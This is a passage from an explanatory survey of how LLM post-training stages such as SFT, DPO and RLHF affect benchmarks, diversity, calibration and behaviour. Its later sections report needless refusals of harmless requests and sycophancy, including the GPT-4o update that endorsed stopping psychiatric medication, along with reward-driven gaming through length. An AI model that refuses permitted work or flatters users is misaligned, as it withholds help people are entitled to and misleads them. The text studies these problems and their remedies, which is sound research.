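DPO accounts for 4.1 of the 4.5 points that the average gained after instruction tuning. AlpacaEval's 21-point rise contributes 1.8 of those 4.1 points, so DPO would have looked much less important in a suite without a chat test. RLVR worked roughly as intended. Its developers trained on grade-school problems, competition problems and checkable instructions, and scores on the three matching tests improved while most others barely changed.

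The 405-billion-parameter version showed a different pattern on MATH, where DPO lowered its score from 63.4 to 59.9 and RLVR then raised it to 67.3. Comparing only the first and last scores would show a gain of 3.9 points and miss the loss from DPO. The average score still rose at both stages, from 77.5 to 79.6 and then to 80.7. These averages can't be compared with the small model's, because the team left out TruthfulQA and changed some of the prompts, but the differences between stages can.

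The institute applied much the same recipe to its own OLMo 2 base models, this time without any programming tests.

| Average score | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 36.9 | 40.6 | 42.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 51.4 | 55.9 | 56.5 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 56.6 | 62.0 | 63.4 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 61.7 | 68.8 | 68.8 |

DPO again added more than RLVR at every size. The gain from DPO grew with model size, from 3.7 points to 7.1. In Tülu 3 it shrank, from 4.1 points at 8 billion parameters to 3.6 at 70 billion and 2.1 at 405 billion, so the gain does not consistently rise or fall with model size.

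RLVR raised the largest OLMo 2 model's MATH score from 46.8 to 49.7, and its GSM8K and IFEval scores by nearly 2 points each. The model's average score barely changed, because its safety score fell from 91.9 to 85.9, which cancelled most of these gains.

The measured gain from RLVR also depends on how many rounds the developers ran. After the first round, the 13-billion-parameter model was worse at mathematics than an earlier development version. The team ran a second round on GSM8K problems alone and a third on MATH problems alone. The final model scored 87.4 on GSM8K and 39.2 on MATH, up from 82.3 and 35.2 after DPO.

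### Olmo 3 Think

The last stage of Olmo 3 Think's training combined checkable tasks with chat prompts whose answers were graded by a language model. For the 32-billion-parameter model, Ettinger and colleagues later extended this stage from 750 steps to 2,300 and released the result as Olmo 3.1. Scores were still rising when they ran out of computing time and had to stop.

| Olmo 3 Think 32B (2025) | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | After longer reinforcement learning (3.1) |
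|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| AlpacaEval | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

DPO helped most with chat and programming, and reinforcement learning with precise instructions. The longer run added 20 points on IFBench, which tests constraints that the researchers had kept out of development. This gain is better evidence of a general skill than the IFEval score, because some of the training prompts used the same types of constraint as IFEval.

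On AlpacaEval, by contrast, reinforcement learning gradually removed the gain from DPO, and the Olmo 3.1 model ended with exactly the score it had after instruction tuning. Someone who compared only the instruction-tuned and final versions would have concluded that neither DPO nor reinforcement learning affected chat.

The fall in IFEval after DPO is probably real, although another table in the same report gives 82.3 instead of 80.6, which would make the drop small enough to be chance. The 7-billion-parameter Think model's score also fell, from 77.9 to 75.9, and those figures are averages of three runs.

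### Olmo 3 Instruct

The Instruct models answer directly. They went through the same three stages, starting from the instruction-tuned Think model, so their SFT scores already include the benefit of that earlier training.

| Olmo 3 Instruct | 7B: SFT | 7B: DPO | 7B: final | 32B: SFT | 32B: DPO | 32B: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
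| IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| AlpacaEval | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| Safety | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

On AIME 2025, reinforcement learning added 34.6 points to the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, but only 1.8 to the Think model of the same size, or 7.4 with the longer run. The Think model had already learned to reason at length from its instruction data, so it had less to gain. Some of the Instruct model's improvement probably comes from writing longer answers. Ettinger and colleagues note that scores on MATH and AIME rise with answer length, and they gave these tests less weight when choosing between final checkpoints, to avoid picking a long-winded model.

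How much a stage adds therefore depends on what earlier stages have already supplied. A developer who moves reasoning traces into instruction tuning or midtraining will see smaller gains from reinforcement learning later.

### Reinforcement learning with and without DPO

Since the stages overlap in this way, DPO might be unnecessary if reinforcement learning follows. Ettinger and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Think model by running 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning starting from both the SFT version and the DPO version. The scores are averages over ten tests.

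| Starting model | Without reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| After SFT and DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 |

DPO added 2.6 points without reinforcement learning and 2.2 points with it, so on average the gains from the two stages mostly did not overlap. But this was a single run, and about a third of the 2.2 points came from GPQA, the noisiest test.

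In the learning curves, the DPO model started ahead and stayed ahead on AlpacaEval, where reinforcement learning did not improve scores. On Omega, a set of mathematics problems whose training portion was part of the reinforcement learning data, both models finished at about the same level. On AIME 2025, the SFT model improved until it came close to the DPO model. The final IFEval scores were also almost identical, at 82.8 for the SFT model and 82.3 for the DPO model, so reinforcement learning made up for the drop in score that DPO had caused on that benchmark.

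The two runs used different prompts, which may have skewed the comparison. The researchers had removed problems that each starting model already solved easily, and they removed more for the DPO model because it solved more. When they trained the SFT model on the prompts selected for the DPO model, it did about as well as before.

A stage's own scores can be a poor guide to its value, as a related result from the Instruct model shows. To counter DPO's bias toward long answers, Ettinger and colleagues removed chat pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. The resulting DPO model was more concise but scored lower on mathematics. During reinforcement learning, though, it trained more stably and overtook the version that had scored higher. Choosing the DPO checkpoint with the best benchmark average would therefore have produced a worse final model. The team suspects that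 a concise model makes better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed per answer in that stage.

### Measurements from 2026

Simplício and colleagues published scores for AMALIA, their 9-billion-parameter model for European Portuguese, before and after DPO. The tests are in Portuguese. The last row gives the share of attacks that led to an unsafe or questionable answer, so lower is better.

| AMALIA 9B | After SFT | After DPO |
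|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 57.0 | 63.5 |
| IFEval | 56.7 | 61.6 |
| Portuguese school exams | 63.1 | 68.4 |
| GSM8K | 58.8 | 52.4 |
| BigBench-Hard (reasoning puzzles) | 50.3 | 47.3 |
| Successful attacks, Multilingual ADV Bench | 1.9% | 0.8% |

Scores on TruthfulQA and IFEval improved, as they had for Tülu 3 8B. The GSM8K score fell by 6.4 points, even though the AMALIA team had added mathematics pairs to prevent a decline, whereas Tülu 3 8B had gained 8.1 points. Safety scores also moved in the opposite direction from Tülu 3's. The AMALIA team had included three sets of safety comparisons, but Tülu 3's preference data also contained safety prompts and the two teams used different tests, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

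Yang and colleagues measured RLHF more directly while developing Nemotron-Cascade 2. After 160 steps of RLHF, the model's score on the hard prompts in Arena-Hard, another chat test judged by a language model, had risen from 71.5 to 80.7, and its creative writing score from 40.6 to 71.2. On-policy distillation from the same starting point reached 85.5 and 71.0 in 52 steps. This comparison favors distillation, because one of the teachers had gone through RLHF and the 52 steps don't include that teacher's training.

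Yang and colleagues saw the same tension between chat and precise instruction following as in Olmo 3. Reinforcement learning on checkable instructions could lower Arena-Hard scores, while RLHF afterward had little effect on instruction following. They therefore trained on instructions first and used RLHF later to recover any losses from the first stage.

NVIDIA also made Nemotron 3 Nano from the same base model, using different post-training. Nemotron-Cascade 2 scores 83.5 on Arena-Hard, against 67.7 for Nano, and 87.2 on LiveCodeBench, against 68.3. Nano is slightly ahead on a test of tool calling, with 53.8 against 52.9. Since the base model is the same, post-training must account for these gaps. The two recipes differ in their data, their stages and the order of the stages, so it isn't clear from the scores which of these differences caused the gaps.

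### Why the data may matter more than the algorithm

Across these models, preference tuning greatly improves scores on tests where a judge compares chat answers. Reinforcement learning with checks improves mathematics and precise instruction following, but often slightly lowers chat scores. General knowledge scores change little after instruction tuning. Other effects change direction from model to model, so they are harder to attribute to the algorithm. For example, DPO raised the IFEval score by 8.3 points for Tülu 3 8B but lowered it for Olmo 3 Think.

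The DPO loss makes the model more likely to write whatever distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones, so its effect on skills such as instruction following and mathematics should depend on the pairs. Ettinger and colleagues tested this by running DPO on one instruction-tuned model with several sets of pairs.

| Preference data | Average | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
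| None (SFT model) | 51.9 | 65.5 | 83.2 | 23.8 |
| Pairs made for OLMo 2 | 55.5 | 71.3 | 84.5 | 35.2 |
| New pairs from mostly strong models, with a GPT judge | 55.4 | 72.2 | 80.8 | 47.5 |
| The same, with weak models added and the worst answer rejected | 57.4 | 72.6 | 82.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3 32B preferred to Qwen3 0.6B, with no judge | 57.6 | 79.1 | 78.6 | 46.1 |
| Judged and unjudged pairs combined | 60.4 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 49.8 |

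The algorithm is the same throughout, but the average gain ranges from 3.5 to 8.5 points. Pairs from the two Qwen3 models raised mathematics scores more than any other single source, but they also lowered IFEval scores the most. Olmo 3 Think's preference data came from the same two models, which probably explains its drop in IFEval. A newer judge and better models did not help until the researchers deliberately made the rejected answers worse, because a model learns little from comparing two good answers.

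The choice of algorithm seems to matter less when developers tune each one properly, as the wide search over settings for DPO and SimPO showed. The one clear exception is Olmo 3 Think's training on Qwen3 32B's answers. More supervised fine-tuning on those answers lowered a development version's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO raised it to 72.9. But DPO also used poorer answers for contrast, so the two methods did not use identical data.

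Reinforcement learning on checkable instructions alone raised IFEval scores but lowered AlpacaEval scores. Adding mathematics, code and graded chat prompts gave a similar IFEval score without the drop on AlpacaEval. The mix did not remove the conflict entirely, since Olmo 3.1, which was trained on it for longer, lost 5 points on AlpacaEval.

Choosing good data is harder than matching prompts to the skills a developer wants. In the DPO trials, extra programming prompts lowered the programming scores. The best amount of data also varied by benchmark. Scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles peaked at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then leveled off or declined, while AIME 2024 scores were still improving. Ettinger and colleagues therefore tuned the dataset size as they would the learning rate, and chose a compromise.

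## What the two stages can take away

A stage of training can improve the scores that developers watch and still make the model worse at something else. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on several language benchmarks. They called this an alignment tax, meaning a loss of performance on other tasks caused by training a model to behave as wanted. Later studies found that models also give less varied answers, become overconfident, and learn habits such as flattery from comparisons, none of which accuracy scores reveal.

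### Benchmark scores

These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models on four tests, with solved examples in the prompt. HellaSwag is scored by accuracy, and the others by how closely the output matches a reference answer.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (questions that need reasoning over a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
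| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Most of the decline in scores on SQuAD, DROP and translation came from PPO, while the decline on HellaSwag came from supervised fine-tuning. This division is approximate because PPO started from a slightly different supervised model than the one in the table. Some scores improved. Accuracy on a test of whether one statement follows from another rose from 61.4% for GPT-3 to 71.1% after PPO.

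How much performance drops depends on the prompt. Without solved examples, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 15.8 after supervised fine-tuning, but with examples it didn't fall. Supervised fine-tuning probably left the model able to do the task but less likely to give the kind of answer the test required when the prompt had no examples. The drop from PPO remained even with examples.

The remedy that Ouyang and colleagues chose, shown in the last column, was to also train the model to predict ordinary pretraining text during PPO. This removed the loss on SQuAD and most of the loss on DROP and translation, and labelers' ratings of the answers hardly changed. But it doubled the training time, and the share of truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA was 68.9%, compared with 75.2% for PPO alone. When the researchers trained a small model for twice as long, its SQuAD and DROP scores fell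 slightly below GPT-3's again.

Strengthening the KL penalty seems simpler, but it did not fully restore performance on SQuAD and DROP. The researchers raised the penalty's coefficient to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, and the reward model's scores dropped sharply. The recovery was probably incomplete because the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect the many skills that pretraining text covers but those prompts don't use.

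### Averaging the parameters

Most developers of open models don't have the original pretraining data, so they need another remedy. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared several on a 3-billion-parameter model. They instruction-tuned it on ShareGPT conversations, then used rejection sampling to train it on Anthropic's preference data. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension steadily got worse. Commonsense scores rose at first and then fell, so a developer who stopped early might have seen no loss on those tests.

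The researchers tried stopping early, penalising changes to the parameters, restricting which changes were possible, and training the model to match its earlier outputs. All of these reduced the tax but also gave up some reward. The best trade-off came from simply averaging the parameters from before and after RLHF:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

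With $\alpha = 0.5$, each parameter is halfway between its old and new values. A developer can try many values of $\alpha$ without further training. The method also beat mixing in pretraining data on two of three kinds of benchmark, even when the researchers used four times as much pretraining data as RLHF data. They suggest that this was still only about 0.01% of the data the model had learned from.

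*Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) reports that averaging the SFT and RLHF models once improved benchmark scores but lost much of the gain in preference. It proposes merging the models repeatedly during training instead. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to reduce the alignment tax by choosing which comparisons to train on.

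### Forgetting behind a stable average

An unchanged benchmark average can hide losses, because a model may forget some facts while getting better at recalling others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared models question by question. They counted the share of questions $F$ that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly after it. On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes come from lucky guesses, so they subtracted an estimate of the share due to chance:

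$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

where $a$ is accuracy and $k$ is the number of options. Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% because 15% of the questions went from right to wrong and 5% went the other way. Chance accounts for 2% of the questions, which leaves forgetting at 13%, more than the ten-point drop in the average.

The team applied this to nearly 30 combinations of model and training. Instruction tuning of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models caused low to moderate forgetting, mostly of cultural and general knowledge, and clear gains in mathematics. Training base models to reason caused about as much forgetting and larger gains. Larger models generally forgot less. Earlier experiments, many of which trained models on one narrow task after another, had found much more severe forgetting.

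Some of the measured forgetting came from the format of the answers rather than a loss of knowledge. A few coding models put their answers inside Python code, where the scoring program could miss them, and others replied with a number when the test required a letter.

Harmon and colleagues also tried averaging, with much less success than Lin and colleagues. Mixing in even a small share of the earlier checkpoint worsened the results for a coding model and one of two reasoning models, though it slightly improved the other reasoning model. Harmon and colleagues suspect that the parameters had moved too far during training for averaging to work. If so, averaging suits a short preference-tuning run better than a long run on new material.

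### Variety

A person who asks a model for ten story ideas wants ten different ideas. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and measured how much they differed in wording, meaning and logic. Models trained with RLHF gave much less varied answers to the same prompt than SFT models did. On some measures, even their answers to different prompts were more alike. But RLHF models performed better on unfamiliar inputs, such as news articles after training on Reddit posts. The study compared RLHF with SFT, so it could not show how much variety SFT had already removed.

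Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, filled this gap by testing 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, from summaries and code to stories and questions about values. Another model converted each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. They measured variety as the average distance between these vectors. The table gives changes as a percentage of the base model's variety. The RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

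| Olmo 3 7B | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | | | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct lost their variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this mainly to the data. Two related models wrote the reasoning traces for Think's instruction tuning, so the answers were much alike, and little variety was left for DPO to remove. Instruct's data came from more sources. Its instruction tuning started from the Think model that had already lost 62% of its variety, so this second round restored some.

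That is good evidence that SFT doesn't always narrow a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) similarly finds that some models start out more varied than the target data and others less, and that fine-tuning can bring either kind closer to the target. The explanation for Olmo 3 is less certain, because Think and Instruct differ in their starting points as well as their data.

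The written-out reasoning itself did not cause the loss of variety. When the Think models had to answer without it, their accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and by 32 on geometry problems, but their answers were no more varied.

The loss of variety is easy to miss because it mostly affects meaning. On a creative writing task, the Think model's stories used more varied wording than the base model's, but their variety in meaning was more than 60% lower. A judge still preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept almost all the variety on this task, but their stories were no better than the base model's. They also scored 50% to 61% on GSM8K, while the fully trained Think model scored 93%.

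### Wrong answers removed, right answers narrowed

Losing variety is good if the missing answers were wrong. A base model's 16 solutions to a math problem differ partly because many contain different mistakes. To separate the removal of wrong answers from a real loss, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety twice on six tasks with checkable answers, first among all the answers and then among only the correct ones. If variety falls by 0.20 among all answers and by 0.12 among correct ones, 60% of the loss is among correct answers and 40% comes from removing wrong ones.

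| Task | Share of the loss that is narrowing among right answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval | 83% |
| Three mathematics tests | 57% to 64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (programming) | Less than 10% |

The HumanEval figure may be too low. Another measure, based on program structure, indicated that Think's correct solutions were quite similar to one another.

Narrowing among right answers matters when a user samples many answers and takes the most common one. With 16 samples, this majority vote raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4. That comparison is a little unfair because Think had almost no room to improve. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and Think without its reasoning both started at about 49%. Voting added 15 points for the RL-Zero model and 7 for Think, whose correct answers were half as varied. On TruthfulQA, voting made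 every model worse because the most common answer was often a popular misconception.

Karouzos and colleagues recommend collecting instruction data from many models instead of one or two. This may only delay the loss, because Think and Instruct ended with nearly the same amount of variety. Asking for variety doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that stories beginning "Once upon a time" varied far less when they came from instruction-tuned models than from base models. The gap remained when the tuned models brainstormed first or were told to write several stories at once and make them different. Larger tuned models generally wrote less varied stories than smaller ones.

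### When one view crowds out another

On contested questions, the variety a model loses may include views that many people hold. Preference tuning can turn a small majority among labelers into a large majority among the model's answers. Suppose 55% of labelers prefer one of two positions, and the reference model gives each position half the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two positions' scores differ by 0.20. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the best policy then gives the majority's position 88% of the time.

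A one-sided default would do little harm if users could easily get the other view by asking for it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether users can. Their questions were about everyday decisions between two reasonable actions, each reflecting a cultural value such as individualism or collectivism. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 toward one side, then tested them on new questions, including some about areas of life that the training didn't cover.

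With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. As training continued, they became worse at following explicit instructions to answer from the other side. DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1 had the same two effects, and a weaker KL penalty made the models harder to steer. The training used only multiple-choice questions, but the effects also spread, more slowly, to answers in the models' own words.

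In most failures, the model could no longer tell which answer matched the requested view. In only a small share could it tell but still gave the other answer. Further training only on recognizing the matching answer restored much of the lost ability and left the default view mostly unchanged. Developers may therefore be able to keep a chosen default without making the model hard to steer. The experiment trained models on one value at a time, so it exaggerates what happens in ordinary post-training, where the data favors many different values.

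The researchers also propose setting a target for how often each view should appear, then maximising the reward while staying close to that target. In their experiments, this increased the reward on one value and moved the mix of views on another closer to the target.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Researchers usually measure this by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence and computing the expected calibration error:

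$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

where $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $n$ is the total. If a model gives all its answers with 90% confidence and gets 45% of them right, the error is 0.45.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) recounts that base models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and RLHF make them less so even when accuracy improves. An early hint came from InstructGPT, whose supervised model was more certain than GPT-3 when choosing between two sentences that differed only in a pronoun, even though neither sentence was correct. OpenAI later found a loss of calibration in GPT-4.

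Newer open models have the same problem, often more severely. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) tested Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

| Model | Base accuracy | Tuned accuracy | Base ECE | Tuned ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
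| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Accuracy hardly changed, but the calibration error grew at least sevenfold in all four because of inflated confidence. On GPQA, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from about 40% to more than 90% with no matching gain in accuracy. The study compares base models with finished ones, so it doesn't show which stage of training made calibration worse.

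Written-out reasoning can also worsen calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models of all sizes were well calibrated when they answered directly, while tuned models were often overconfident. When base models reasoned before answering math problems, they became underconfident. Current models often reason at length, so post-training is not the only cause of their poor calibration.

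Overconfidence after tuning has several plausible causes. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier evidence that reward models score confident answers higher whether or not they are correct, so PPO trains the chat model to sound sure. Most benchmarks also give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing is the better strategy. Microsoft AI's honesty reward removes that incentive by ranking declining to answer above a confident mistake.

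### Restoring calibration

Hu and colleagues averaged the parameters of the base and tuned models, much as Lin and colleagues had done with models before and after RLHF. For Llama 3.1 8B, a mixture weighted 70% toward the tuned model scored 33.0% on GPQA, above both the base model (31.5%) and the tuned one (29.1%). The mixture's calibration error was 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the tuned model. Choosing the best mixture for each test somewhat overstates the gains a developer should expect, but an even mixture also worked well across benchmarks.

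Averaging the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 12B also restored some variety in open-ended answers. But the base model has had no safety training, and toxicity increased as its share of the mixture grew. A developer would have to repeat the safety tests on any mixture before releasing it.

A user without access to the parameters can ask the model to state its confidence in words. For instruction-tuned models, these statements have tended to be better calibrated than the probabilities the models give their answers. But *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that after reinforcement learning, stated confidence tends to bunch at a few high values, even when the training rewards accurate confidence. Supervised fine-tuning on well-calibrated examples before reinforcement learning reduced the bunching. With one training method, the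 rank correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.62 to 0.98 on mathematics, but only from 0.55 to 0.64 on general reasoning.

*CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence before and after it reasons. The first statement should match how often the model solves that problem over many attempts, and the second should reflect whether this answer is right. The method improved calibration on mathematics and question answering with little loss of accuracy.

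### Flattery

A sycophantic model tells users what they seem to want to hear. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found that RLHF made models, especially larger ones, more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested five assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and found that all five were sycophantic in several ways. For example, they rated a text more highly if the user claimed to have written it, and dropped correct answers when the user asked "Are you sure?"

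The researchers traced part of the problem to the comparisons. Both human raters and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a truthful one that didn't. Preference tuning then reinforces agreement along with whatever else the raters liked. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that instruction tuning also made PaLM models more likely to agree with users' opinions.

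The best-known case began on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon reported that it praised trivial messages extravagantly and endorsed dangerous decisions, such as stopping psychiatric medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The company had not tested properly for flattery before the release and had set aside doubts from testers who felt something was off. The case resembles reward overoptimization, except that the faulty signal came directly from users.

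Benchmarks from 2025 still found frequent flattery. SycEval, which uses mathematical and medical questions, found it in 58% of cases across GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models, counting cases where pressure from the user moved the model to the right answer. On BrokenMath, which presents false mathematical statements as true, the best model went along with them 29% of the time. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than its predecessor on flattery and on encouraging users' delusions. Companies now publish such figures with their releases, but they use different tests, so the results are hard to compare.

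One early remedy for flattery was to fine-tune the model on synthetic examples in which it disagrees with users' false statements. This reduced flattery on new prompts without lowering general benchmark scores. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) worked out how RLHF amplifies a bias toward agreement that is present in the preference comparisons, and derived a reward penalty for unwarranted agreement. Product features can work against such remedies. For example, MIT researchers reported in 2026 that adapting an assistant to a user over many sessions can increase flattery.

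### Long answers

Judges also tend to prefer longer answers. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) used length as the only reward during PPO. The model won slightly more comparisons than the SFT model it started from, so a small gain in win rate can come from length alone. Rewards that also measured relevance and varied with the type of request helped limit the alignment tax.

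Developers can correct for length in the DPO loss, as Lambert and colleagues did, or when choosing preference pairs, as Ettinger and colleagues did.

### Needless refusals

Safety training can teach a model to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For instance, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because of the word "kill". According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), a small amount of safety data makes models refuse unsafe requests with little loss on standard benchmarks. Too much of it, or poorly chosen examples, leads to needless refusals.

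A test of only harmful requests cannot detect refusals of safe ones, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Developers therefore also need safe prompts that look unsafe, both for testing and as training examples with helpful answers. Microsoft AI's final round of reinforcement learning shows that a developer can also reduce such refusals late in training.

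## Do the stages teach new abilities or bring out existing ones?

Some researchers think a model acquires nearly all its abilities in pretraining, and that later stages only change which ones it uses in response to a plain request. Others think the later stages also add new abilities. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that makes behavior the model can already produce more likely from training that expands the set of behaviors it can produce. Fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning can each have either effect. Good example answers can teach a model behavior it would not have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may only amplify what it already did.

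Researchers test whether training taught an ability or brought out an existing one by trying to get the behavior from the untuned model with a better prompt or with many attempts. If they succeed, the ability was already there, but a failure proves little, as Nordby noted about prompts. This makes it easier to show that training brought out an ability than that it taught one.

### A thousand examples

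*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known argument that the stages bring out existing abilities. Its "superficial alignment hypothesis" holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align the model.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" (2023) describes a model, LIMA, made by fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, with no preference tuning. The researchers took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and drew the last 50 from a collection of language tasks. The requests varied widely, but the answers shared the tone of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They preferred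 LIMA's answer or called a tie in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than a model the team had trained from the same base on 52,000 examples.

In a test with a smaller model, training on up to 16 times as much data from the same source did not improve the model's answers, but using more varied requests and better example answers did. LIMA was trained only on single exchanges, yet it could hold a simple conversation. Adding 30 example dialogues to its training data raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76% and reduced failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. The test covered only ten conversations, but 30 dialogues could hardly have taught the model to converse from scratch.

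### Getting the same behavior from a prompt

If tuning mostly selects a format, a prompt might have the same effect. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested this with URIAL, a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens. It contains general instructions and three example answers in the friendly, well-organised style of a chat model. GPT models rated the resulting answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

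| Model | Base model with a plain template | Base model with URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The prompt closed most of the gap between the weakest model and its tuned version, and the two stronger models outperformed theirs. Lin and colleagues accept that coding, mathematics and tool use may still need tuning.

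They also had the chat version of Llama 2 7B write answers, always taking its most likely token, and checked how highly the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. On average, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's top choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The rest mostly concerned style or safety, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot". The facts in an answer mostly appeared where the two models agreed.

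The percentage of tokens on which the base and chat models agree is good evidence about ordinary chat, but it overstates how alike the models are. At every position, the base model predicted the next token from text the chat model had written. Suppose the two models agree on 95% of the tokens in a 200-token solution to a math problem. If one of the ten disagreements determines the method, the base model might have gone wrong there by itself, yet the percentage counts that token the same as any other.

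### Training without requests

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed even more of the usual training. They fine-tuned a base model on LIMA's answers with the requests left blank, so nothing in the data connected an answer to a request. They also tried fine-tuning on a single narrow task. They then used a GPT-style judge on AlpacaEval to compare each model with an ordinary instruction-tuned version. A 50% win rate would mean equal quality.

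| Change to Llama 2 7B | Win rate against the instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| Training on LIMA's answers without requests | 43.3% |
| Training on grade-school math | 23.7% |
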